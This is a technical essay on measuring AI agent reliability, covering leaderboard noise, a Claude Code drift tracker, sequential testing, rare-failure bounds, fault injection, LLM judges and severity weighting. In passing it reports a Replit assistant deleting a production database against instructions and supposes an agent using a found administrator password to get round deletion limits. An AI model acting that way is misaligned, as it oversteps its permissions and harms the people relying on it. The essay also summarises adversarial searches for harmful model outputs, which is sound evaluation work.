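Small differences in score look more reliable than they are when the analysis ignores the limited number of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts every task at least five times, for at least 445 runs. The analysis *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* grouped the runs by task and found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard differed by no more than noise. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

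Sometimes a team only wants to know whether the candidate is worse on the tasks in its suite. The variation between tasks then drops out of the formula, and extra trials can make the estimate as precise as the team's budget allows. Bjarnason and colleagues' table of passes applies to this kind of comparison. The comparison suits a short list of tasks that must always work, but it doesn't support a claim about all of the shop's customers.

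### Small canaries and long lists of measures

A canary has few runs of the candidate and many of the incumbent. The large control group reduces the number of candidate runs needed, but only up to a point. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes 6,424 runs of each configuration if traffic splits evenly. If the candidate gets 5% of traffic, it takes about 3,640 candidate runs, and even an unlimited control group would reduce this only to about 3,490.

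At the online shop's 10,000 requests a week, the even split needs about nine days and the 5% canary needs more than seven weeks. Collecting more results from the incumbent won't make a small canary sensitive to a one-point loss.

Every additional measure raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests 12 independent measures at the 5% level, at least one will flag a harmless candidate 46% of the time. Bhardwaj corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It uses p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing had got worse. The smallest of the 12 p-values has to be below 5%/12, or about 0.4%. If it is, the next smallest has to be below 5%/11, and so on until one is not below its threshold.

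Correcting for multiple measures makes real regressions harder to detect. With a significance threshold of 0.4%, detecting a drop from 90% to 87% takes about 2,700 runs of each configuration instead of 1,400. A team can avoid most of the extra runs by choosing one main measure before the test and using the others to look for explanations.

### The January 2026 alarm about Claude Code

MarginLab, an independent company, runs Claude Code every day on the same 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems, and publishes the pass rate. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a later version of the tracker, which MarginLab built after Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults had degraded Claude. It also records token use, running time and the number of tool calls.

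In late January 2026, the tracker showed a 30-day pass rate of about 54%, against a baseline of 58%, and labelled the drop statistically significant. The 30-day rate came from 655 runs, or about 13 full days of testing. Many users took the drop as proof that Claude Code had got worse.

If 58% is an exact figure, the 95% margin for 655 runs is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) ≈ 3.8 points

A fall of four points just exceeds that. Two more successes out of 655 would have removed the significance.

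The four-point fall was labelled significant on the assumption that the 58% baseline was exact, but the baseline is also a measurement. If it too came from 655 runs, the margin for the difference between the two periods is about 5.4 points, and the fall is not significant. The baseline would need roughly 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing, for a four-point fall to be significant.

The later tracker also seems to treat its baseline as exact. It gives significance thresholds of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The 50-run threshold matches a calculation that assumes an exact baseline. At the same pass rate, that calculation gives about 5.2 and 2.6 for the other two, so the tracker's figures are slightly too low even on that assumption. If the baseline were as uncertain as a one-day, 50-run result, the one-day threshold would be more than 19 points.

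The tracker repeats the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out and the simple formula overstates the noise. If results on each task varied as much between runs as in Bjarnason and colleagues' median configuration, the margin for comparing two periods of 655 runs would be about 3.6 points, and the fall would again be significant. However, runs on the same day may share a busy server or a slow network, which would widen the margin. The overall percentages aren't enough to determine whether the fall is significant, and a paired analysis of the results for each task and day would give a better answer.

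A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then announced that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back on 28 January. These dates don't fit a 30-day decline well, though the announcement appeared to confirm the alarm. A four-point fall over 655 runs means about 26 extra failures. Three days of testing contain at most 150 runs, so for the fault to account for them all, the pass rate on those days would have had to fall from 58% to about 40%. If the fault affected only two days of tests, the rate would have had to fall to 32%.

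Such a collapse would have stood out in the daily results. If the fault had lowered the pass rate to 50% for three days, it would have caused 12 extra failures and explained less than half of the fall. The harness fault was real, but it probably doesn't account for most of the four-point fall. The rest could be chance, a baseline that happened to be high, or another problem. The announcement gave no estimate of the fault's effect.

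One of the creators of SWE-bench suggested running each of 300 tasks five to ten times a day. MarginLab put the cost of its 50 daily runs at $100 to $150 in API charges, or $2 to $3 each. At that rate, the larger programme would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

### Checking before the test is finished

A tracker that checks for significance every day can also report false drops. Even if nothing changes for a month, each day has a 2.5% chance of a result significantly below the baseline. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one such result is 53%.

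A team that checks an A/B test repeatedly as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant difference, is more likely to get a false positive because each check is another chance for random variation to produce one. If two configurations are equally good and the team applies an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each tenth of the planned runs, it will find a significant difference at some point about 19% of the time. With five evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 14%.

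Stopping at the first good result is just as misleading. Suppose the candidate has a true success rate of 87% against the incumbent's 90%, and the team compares them after every 50 runs of each. Nearly half the time, the candidate will look at least as good as the incumbent in at least one of the first four checks, and a team eager to release will stop there.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this by making the stopping rule part of the test. The team picks two success rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the unacceptable rate. With 90% and 80%, the scoring works like this:

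- A success changes the score by log(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.
- A failure changes it by log(0.20/0.10), or +0.693.
- The team rejects the candidate when the score reaches log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. It accepts the candidate when the score falls to log(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.

These limits keep the false-alarm rate at about 5% and the rate of missed regressions at about 10%, even though the team checks after every run. The test rejects the change if the first five runs all fail and accepts it if the first 20 all succeed. It takes longer if the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, with an average of about 78 runs at 85%. A single test may take much longer, so teams usually limit the number of runs.

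Wald's test in this form compares one configuration with an acceptable rate and, like the MarginLab tracker, treats that rate as exact. This is reasonable if the team requires 90% from any candidate, but not if 90% is an estimate from 50 runs of the incumbent.

Always-valid tests extend the idea to open-ended comparisons between two configurations. Suppose traffic splits evenly between them. If they are equally reliable, each new failure is equally likely to come from either one. If the candidate fails twice as often, two thirds of the failures will come from it. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 whenever the candidate fails and by 2/3 whenever the incumbent fails.

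When the configurations are equally reliable, the average of the score stays at 1:

½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1

A score with this property has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter how often the team looks or how long the test runs. The team can therefore raise an alarm at 20 without deciding in advance how many checks to run. If the candidate's failure rate has doubled, the score reaches 20 after about 53 failures on average. In the shop's A/B test, with failure rates of 5% and 10%, that would take about half a day.

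Practical versions allow for many possible effect sizes instead of assuming that the rate has doubled. Lindon and co-authors described in 2022 how Netflix uses always-valid tests to detect regressions in software deployments. These tests have less power than a fixed test run once, at the planned end, but they suit a canary, where an early alarm can prevent harm. A score that has not reached 20 doesn't mean the candidate is safe, since a small regression may take weeks to detect.

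### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has separate rules for its three verdicts, depending on whether the team is testing one configuration or comparing two.

To check one configuration against a required rate, AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The configuration passes if the whole interval lies at or above the requirement, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Anything else is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the outcome depends on the number of runs:

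| Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

AgentAssay fails a candidate if its comparison with the incumbent gives a p-value below the chosen level and an observed drop of at least δ, the smallest drop that matters. The candidate passes if the p-value is not below that level and the test had enough power to detect a drop of δ. All other results are inconclusive. Without the power requirement, a candidate could pass just because a suite of 20 runs showed no significant drop.

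The rule for failing a candidate has a flaw, though. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the candidate will fail at most about half the time, however many runs the team makes. According to Bhardwaj's theorem, the check would catch such a drop with 90% probability, or whatever power the team has chosen, but the proof leaves out the condition on the observed drop. A team that wants to catch ten-point drops reliably should either remove that condition or set its threshold well below ten points.

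The paper's worked example also contains errors. The example tests whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time, with a δ of ten percentage points, a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. The table compares the number of runs given in the paper with the number calculated from its formulas.

| | Stated | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 109 | 190 |
| Expected sequential runs if the rate is still 90% | 52 | 54 |
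| Expected sequential runs if the rate has fallen to 80% | 34 | 54 |

(The formula for the middle row also has a sign error as printed, and gives −54.)

The sequential test saves about half the runs, which is useful when each run costs several dollars. It compares one configuration with a fixed rate of 90%, and a fixed-size test of the same question needs about 102 runs. The 72% saving implied by the corrected figures is too high, because the formula that gives 190 runs includes a factor of two meant for comparing two measured rates.

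Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. The reduction may be this large because pass rates stayed at 100%, and an agent that never fails passes the test after 20 runs. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that fails 10% of the time.

To compare two versions, the team needs 215 runs of each to detect the same drop at the same error rates, according to Bhardwaj's other formula.

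### What enough runs would cost

An agent run costs from about three cents in Bhardwaj's experiments to as much as $15 in his estimate for complex runs. The HAL leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists a total of $87.16 for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, or about $1.94 per task if the set has 45 tasks, which fits the reported percentages. Claude Opus 4.1 cost almost four times as much on the same benchmark and solved fewer tasks.

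Snorkel AI (2026) reports average output costs ranging from $0.53 for GPT-5.5 to $3.43 for Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of demanding software tasks. These figures appear to be per attempt, and they exclude input tokens, which can be a large share of the total cost.

For an unpaired test with 80% power, the total cost of running both configurations is:

| Drop to detect | Total runs | At $0.03 a run | At $1.94 a run | At $15 a run |
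|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 310 | $9 | $601 | $4,650 |
| 90% to 87% | 2,792 | $84 | $5,416 | $41,880 |
| 58% to 55% | 6,748 | $202 | $13,091 | $101,220 |

For a team with a cheap agent, most of the expense is writing enough tasks. A team that pays $15 a run can't afford to look for a three-point drop after every prompt edit. Pairing would reduce the middle row to about 1,240 runs, or about $2,400 at $1.94 a run, if only 9% of tasks change result. A team could also test several edits together before a release, but it would then have to find which edit caused any drop.

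Many teams will run 50 tasks once and report no significant difference. Suppose the incumbent solves 45 tasks and the candidate solves 43. If the results are treated as two separate samples, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a true drop of almost 15 points.

A result of no significant difference should also change the team's belief very little. Suppose one harness edit in five lowers the success rate from 90% to 87%, and the others do no harm. The 50-task suite has 12% power to detect that drop, so if it finds no significant difference, the probability that the edit was harmful falls only from 20% to about 19%. With 1,400 runs of each configuration, which give 80% power, it would fall to 5%.

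## Rare failures and failures confined to particular conditions

Some of the most serious failures, such as a double refund or a deleted customer record, may happen once in a thousand runs or less often. A test will usually contain none of them, so the team has to work out which failure rates a test with no failures rules out.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a candidate fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

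(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug companies use it when a side effect they were worried about did not appear in a trial.

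After 500 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of appearing in those 500 runs. To bound the rate at 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total for the same bound. Even a candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

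A run counts as clean if nobody saw a failure, even if one occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises medical researchers on reading such results, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. If an agent's grader catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(0.8n), or 0.75% after 500 clean runs. If every run lasted two minutes, the results provide no evidence about faults that take an hour to appear.

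Comparing two low failure rates takes far more runs than setting an upper bound on one. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate and 80% power, the team needs about 18,500 runs of each configuration. It would expect about 19 failures from the incumbent and 37 from the candidate. With its traffic split evenly, the online shop would take nearly four weeks to collect these runs.

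Large companies can detect rarer failures, but they have a limit too. Before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above their detection threshold of about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. The rule of three gives the same bound for 100,000 conversations without a failure. A service with a million conversations a day would still have about 30 cases a day at that rate.

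### Rare everywhere, or common in a rare state

Two agents can both fail once in 1,000 runs for different reasons. One has a 0.1% chance of failing on any run. The other fails only in a state that occurs in 0.5% of runs, such as after the harness has summarised the conversation twice, and it fails in 20% of those runs.

The team can only run the first agent more times, but it could deliberately create the state in which the second sometimes fails. Fourteen runs in that state would have a 95% chance of including a failure, while runs outside it would never reveal the problem. A suite of 60 tasks drawn at random from live requests has only a 26% chance of containing the state, and if the state depends on the task, repeating each task 50 times would not improve that chance. So even if all 3,000 of those runs succeeded, they would not show that the failure rate on new requests is at most 1 in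 1,000.

The same distinction applies to ordinary losses of quality. Suppose the current configuration succeeds in 90% of sessions, and a harness edit lowers the success rate to 70% in a group that makes up 5% of sessions, without affecting the rest. The overall rate falls by one point, to 89%, and detecting that fall takes about 11,600 sessions of each configuration. Within the affected group, the rate falls by 20 points, and detecting that takes about 47 of the group's sessions for each configuration.

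The team would need about 940 ordinary sessions with each configuration to collect 47 affected ones, which is still a twelfth of the number needed for the overall comparison. The fault doesn't affect the other 95% of sessions, so including them only adds noise. Anthropic's idle-session bug was this kind of fault, because it could appear only in sessions that had been inactive for over an hour.

The rule of three also applies within a group. If 1,000 clean sessions include 50 that were idle for an hour, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for all sessions but 6% for the idle ones.

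### Choosing which group to examine

Before a release, when no one has found the bug yet, the edit itself is often the best guide to which conditions to test. For example, code that removes old reasoning "if the session has been idle for more than an hour" contains the condition that needs testing. The team can list every condition that an edit adds or changes, then check sessions on both sides of it. For a one-hour idle limit, it would test gaps of 59 and 61 minutes, with several messages after each, because the bug caused lasting harm only after the first cleanup.

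Reading the edit doesn't reveal a failure condition that lies outside it. The Codex hardening change, for example, caused slowdowns only on machines with libraries in unusual places. Past incidents suggest some groups worth checking every time: long conversations, resumed sessions, many connected tools, unusual operating systems, languages other than English, and runs with a tool error. The trace has to record the relevant property. If it stores the time of each model call but not the number of summaries, the team can find idle sessions but can't tell which of them had repeated summaries.

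Failures can be concentrated in groups of inputs that no one would think to check separately. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models school mathematics problems made from templates, with about 100,000 variations of each template. In one template, a recipe combines teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio. On this template, 86% of one model's failures occurred when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. In those cases, the model tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. On another template, 82% of a different model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

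A computer can search traces for such patterns, but the worst group in a long list often looks bad by chance. Suppose the true success rate is 90% everywhere, and the team examines 100 groups of 50 sessions. There is a 61% chance that at least one group will have an observed success rate of 78% or lower. The team should therefore use one batch of sessions to find a suspicious group and a fresh batch to check whether it really fails more often.

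If the team names its groups in advance, it can correct for their number and still need far fewer sessions than the overall test. With 20 groups and a significance threshold of 0.25% for each, detecting the fall from 90% to 70% takes about 100 affected sessions of each configuration, up from 47 without the correction. Collecting them takes about 2,000 ordinary sessions, compared with 11,600 for the overall test.

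### Oversampling risky cases

Once the team suspects a group, it can test that group more heavily than its share of traffic and correct for this afterwards. Each run gets a weight, which is its group's share of live traffic divided by its share of the test. (This is a form of importance sampling.)

Suppose resumed sessions make up 5% of the shop's traffic, and the team runs 500 resumed and 500 ordinary sessions. A resumed session has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If 25 resumed sessions fail and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is

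(25 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.25%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 2.5%, ten times too high. But a single failure among the ordinary sessions would raise the weighted estimate to 0.44%. The method saves runs only if most failures are in the group the team oversampled.

Kim and colleagues use an algorithm to find the cases where a model is likely to fail. It starts with random problems, records which values appear in the failures, makes those values more common in the next round, and repeats. In the best case, for one model on one template, this needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for equally precise results. It also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, one model failed 0.025% of the time and another failed 0.061% of the time.

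The estimate is unbiased only if the test can include every case in which a failure is possible. If the team stops testing ordinary sessions, failures in those sessions count as zero. Kim and colleagues therefore mix some of the original random sampling into every test. The estimate also requires the correct share of live traffic for each type of session. If resumed sessions rise to 10% of traffic, the estimate should rise from 0.25% to 0.5%.

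Their results probably overstate what an agent team could save. They measured answers chosen by majority vote among several attempts, and voting removes scattered errors but leaves systematic ones. For one model, the saving rose from 3.7 times with four attempts to 16.4 times with sixteen. They also left out pairs of models and templates with too few failures to measure, which are the cases where a team most needs help. In addition, customer conversations don't come from templates with known lists of values.

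Oversampling can also work on a model's responses to one fixed request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, then weighted each response by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which teams that use a model through an API don't have.

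Their results also suggest that a golden task that always uses one wording may be a poor guide to other customers who want the same thing. They asked models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely words, but to 74% at least once when it made 10,000 random attempts at each question. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of 25 rewordings. The lowest estimates are uncertain because the researchers checked them against only 10,000 ordinary samples. The study covered single replies from models without a separate reasoning stage, so its probabilities can't be assumed to hold for agents.

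### Injecting faults

Some failures happen only after a rare event outside the agent, such as a payment service timing out after it has taken the money. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that such faults can be too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. Testers can instead cause them deliberately, a technique called fault injection.

Injecting faults to test a system is a practice older than language-model agents. Netflix deliberately broke parts of its own production systems to check that the rest kept working, an approach called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to agents, using adjustable sets of faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds wrong content, delays and badly formatted data to tool results at the interface between agent and tool.

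Suppose the shop's payment service times out on one refund in 500. The team injects a timeout into 100 test refunds, and the candidate pays twice in ten of them. The estimated rate of double payment is then

1/500 × 10/100 = 1/5,000

To rule out a rate that high without injection, the team would need about 15,000 clean refunds.

The multiplication is correct only if the injected fault behaves like the real one. If the test tool cancels the payment whenever it reports a timeout, a second attempt is harmless and the candidate will look safe. If the tool always completes the payment but the real service does so only half the time, the estimate will be double what it should be. The 1-in-500 frequency must also come from live records, because an injection test can't measure it.

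The results also need careful interpretation. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected four kinds of fault into simulated shop and airline tasks across 1,191 runs. In one kind, the tool reported changing a flight reservation when it hadn't. An agent that then told the customer the flight had changed was wrong, but it might have said this before or after reading the unchanged reservation.

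Across all four faults, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and contradictory evidence appeared at some point. In 17 of these, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information, and the agent still went wrong. In the other 27, the agent didn't yet have the evidence when it first used the information, so these runs don't show it disregarding evidence. Making the agent read the reservation before it replies may fix those 27.

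### Searching for failures

An adversarial search looks for inputs that make the agent fail. A person or another model writes a difficult request, observes the result, and keeps changing the request to make the result worse. This can reveal in minutes a fault that random testing would take months to find, and the team can add the request that caused the failure to its golden tasks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can find one so unusual that no user would ever trigger it, or miss a common one because the searcher looked in the wrong place or stopped too early. A search also doesn't measure the failure rate, because the searcher chose the requests for being difficult. OpenAI's tests built from troublesome prompts had the same weakness.

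When a team compares two configurations, it should search both equally hard for failures. If it spends a week attacking the candidate and relies on old tests for the current configuration, the candidate will look worse for that reason alone.

Probability estimates based on a search can also be too low for rare behaviours. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one method that searches for triggering inputs and weights them often finds none for the rarest behaviours, so its estimate is zero even though the true rate isn't.

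*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe behaviour in steps. One measure of severity is the number of words a model produces when a prompt makes it ramble. The method keeps the prompts with the longest responses, makes small changes to them, and discards any change that shortens the response to below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If each of two steps keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the final prompts exceed the length of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

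This method needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length does, and so might the number of times an agent repeats a tool call, but deleting a customer database is a yes-or-no outcome with no intermediate values. The prompts were also artificially built from random points in another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities apply to those prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in live use.

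### Counting near misses

A near miss is a run that ended well even though the agent skipped a precaution, such as checking for an existing refund before retrying a payment that had timed out. An outcome check passes the run in this example because the customer still gets the right amount.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) measures near misses in simulated customer service, where the agent changed stored data without first looking up something the company's policy required. It counts them in runs that passed, which a dashboard would record as successes. In these runs, a standard agent made 25.4% of its changes this way in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. With the policy guidance that the paper proposes, the rates were 15.6% and 34.7%.

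Because near misses are common, a team can compare their rates between configurations with far fewer runs than rare failures require. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the airline tasks takes about 210 changes from each configuration, assuming the changes are independent. Detecting a rise in double refunds from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 18,500 runs of each configuration.

The near-miss count is useful only if near misses and real failures rise and fall together. An edit that lets the agent reuse order details from earlier in the conversation would increase skipped lookups, perhaps without causing harm. Another edit could make the agent perform every lookup but disregard the results, which would lower the count without preventing failures. A count of zero can also be misleading. *PolicyGuide* found no near misses in its telecom tasks, but warns that the check it used there had stopped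 distinguishing between agents.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone cases

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that never appeared in the test. They first estimate each request's failure probability, for example by running the request many times. One request may fail in 1% of attempts and another in 0.001%. As a service receives more requests, the highest failure probability among them tends to rise. They found that this rise often follows a regular pattern, which they extrapolate to a larger number of requests.

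Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds. In their model, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the first two rows of this table come from a test:

| One request in | Fails with probability of at least | −ln of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 |

The last column falls by a third from the first row to the second. The other two rows come from assuming that it keeps falling by a third with each row. The actual method instead fits a line through the ten most failure-prone requests in the test.

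Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from a model's weights. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would produce a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

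Angell and colleagues later used their more direct probability estimates for a similar purpose. They used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of harmful questions to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test, because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the sample, and rewordings of the same question could be in both.

Any such forecast assumes that live requests resemble the test requests. If no test session was ever idle, a line fitted to the ten worst requests will not predict a fault that requires an idle hour. Because the line is fitted to only ten requests, another sample of requests can also give a noticeably different forecast. Cost is a further obstacle for agents. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, which would cost $3,000 at three cents a run and $194,000 at $1.94. A team could reduce the cost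 by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the worst.

### When most flags are false alarms

All of these methods need someone or something to recognise the failures. Suppose an LLM judge catches 90% of failed runs and wrongly flags only 1% of successful ones. Among 100,000 runs with a failure rate of 0.1%, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed runs | 90 | 10 |
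| 99,900 successful runs | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. The judge is accurate by most standards, but there are so many successful runs that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the failures.

If the team compares the judge's raw flags for two configurations, a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the share of flagged runs only from 1.09% to 1.18%. Detecting that difference takes about 175,000 runs of each configuration. The standard correction for judge errors would make the estimated failure rates right on average, but it wouldn't remove the noise from false alarms.

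Two-stage review removes most of it. The judge reads every run, and people read only the flagged runs and count the failures they confirm. If the people make no mistakes, the confirmed rates are 0.09% and 0.18%, and the team needs about 20,600 runs of each configuration. The judge would flag about 470 of the 41,200 total runs. At five minutes per run, people would need about 39 hours to review the flagged runs, compared with more than 3,400 hours to read every run.

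A slower, more careful judge could sit between the two stages. If it kept 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, the 1,089 flags from 100,000 runs would shrink to about 136, of which 63% would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because the second judge is likely to have difficulty with the same runs that misled the first. Each extra stage also discards some real failures.

Nobody reviews the ten failures that the first judge missed. The team could read a random sample of unflagged runs, but only about one in 9,900 is a failure. Even if people read 3,000 of them and found no failures, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 99 missed failures among the 98,911 unflagged runs. A more practical check is to give the judge known failures, including some made by fault injection, and count how many it catches. This measures how well the judge catches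 those kinds of failures, and it may do worse on others.

### One deletion among thousands of small errors

A success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose the incumbent makes 500 harmless mistakes in 10,000 runs, such as an awkward reply or a missing link. In the same number of runs, the candidate makes 450 harmless mistakes and deletes the shop's order history once. The success rate rises from 95% to 95.49%, so the release would pass a gate based on it.

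*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure, the rate of a specified event and the expected severity as separate targets. The deletion barely affects the probability of failure but accounts for most of the expected severity.

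Weighting failures by severity seems an obvious solution. Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of an agent as

1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

where a violation means breaking a set rule, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would otherwise look good. They treat any decline in safety as a reason for concern by itself.

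Keeping the score separate is right, but the score can still hide the worst cases because its weights count the most severe kind of violation, such as deleting a database, only four times as much as a minor one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits the most severe kind in 1% of tasks.

Weighting failures by their financial cost instead of using fixed weights doesn't solve the problem, because the failure rate is so uncertain. If losing the order history costs £200,000, one deletion in 10,000 runs gives an estimated loss of £20 per run. But one deletion is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so the expected loss could be between 50p and £111 per run. Even if the test had contained no deletions, the expected loss could be as high as £60 per run, by the rule of three.

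A team should count each kind of destructive action separately and stop the release after a single one, just as it would stop a canary rollout. The count should include attempts that a safeguard blocked. Three blocked deletions in a week would be an important warning, even though they did no damage and the runs may have counted as successes.

Some actions are so severe that no realistic number of test runs can show they are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. The shop can't demonstrate a rate of one lost database in ten million runs either, but it can give the agent a database account without permission to delete tables. An ordinary software test can check this restriction, because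 the database enforces it the same way every time, whatever the model does.

Such limits have to cover every route to the action. An agent that can't delete a table might still overwrite each row with blanks, or find an administrator's password in a file and use it in a shell command. The shop can cap the number of records changed per run, keep passwords out of the agent's reach, require a person's approval for larger changes, and store backups where the agent has no access. It should retest these limits after every harness edit, because a new tool or a changed default can open a route that was closed.

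## When an old reliability record can be applied to a changed agent

Suppose the shop's agent has handled 10,000 requests without a wrong refund. By the rule of three, wrong refunds happen at most about once in 3,300 requests. Then someone edits the harness, and the team has to decide how much those runs from the old configuration still count as evidence about the new one.

### Three policies

The strictest policy is to restart the count after every change. Its main advantage is that nobody has to judge which edits are harmless. Otherwise, that judgment often falls to the engineer who wants to release the edit. The hardening of Codex and the word limits in Claude Code both looked safe to the people who made those changes.

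But under this policy, an agent that changes often never builds up a long record. With 10,000 requests and two releases a week, each configuration handles about 5,000 requests, so even if none fail, the team can't put an upper bound below 0.06% on the failure rate. With 18 releases a week, as in the busiest coding agent that Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted, the limit would be about 0.5%. The policy also gives the team a reason to postpone repairs, since each one erases the record.

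A second policy keeps the whole record if the candidate passes the usual checks. Most edits do no harm, and this policy lets a team release a fix the same day, but checks built to catch harmful edits can still miss losses that matter. A single run of a 50-task suite gives little evidence about whether an edit lowered the success rate by three points, and it is very unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. A team that relies on such a suite to keep claiming one wrong refund in 3,300 is mostly assuming that the edit didn't change the error rate.

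The third policy keeps part of the record, depending on what the edit can affect and how the candidate performs in new runs. It uses all the evidence and directs testing to the edits that need it. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what to keep, and a team in a hurry will keep too much. Setting the rules before anyone proposes an edit helps prevent this.

### A typo fix, a pruning rule and a new tool

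The second policy works well enough for a spelling correction in the system prompt, such as changing "recieved" to "received". Most of the old record of 10,000 runs can be kept, but the change still deserves a short test. Even a correction that preserves the meaning changes the text of every model call, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings could greatly change the probability of a rare answer. The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Correcting "now" to "not" in "Items in transit are now refundable" reverses the shop's refund policy.

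The next edit is a context-pruning rule that drops tool results more than ten steps old. In a run of ten steps or fewer, the candidate sends the model the same prompts as the incumbent. The code that assembles prompts is ordinary software, so the team can verify this by rebuilding the prompts from stored traces with both versions and comparing them. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* applies the same reasoning to conventional programs, where an update to one component may affect only some execution paths and the others need no new measurement.

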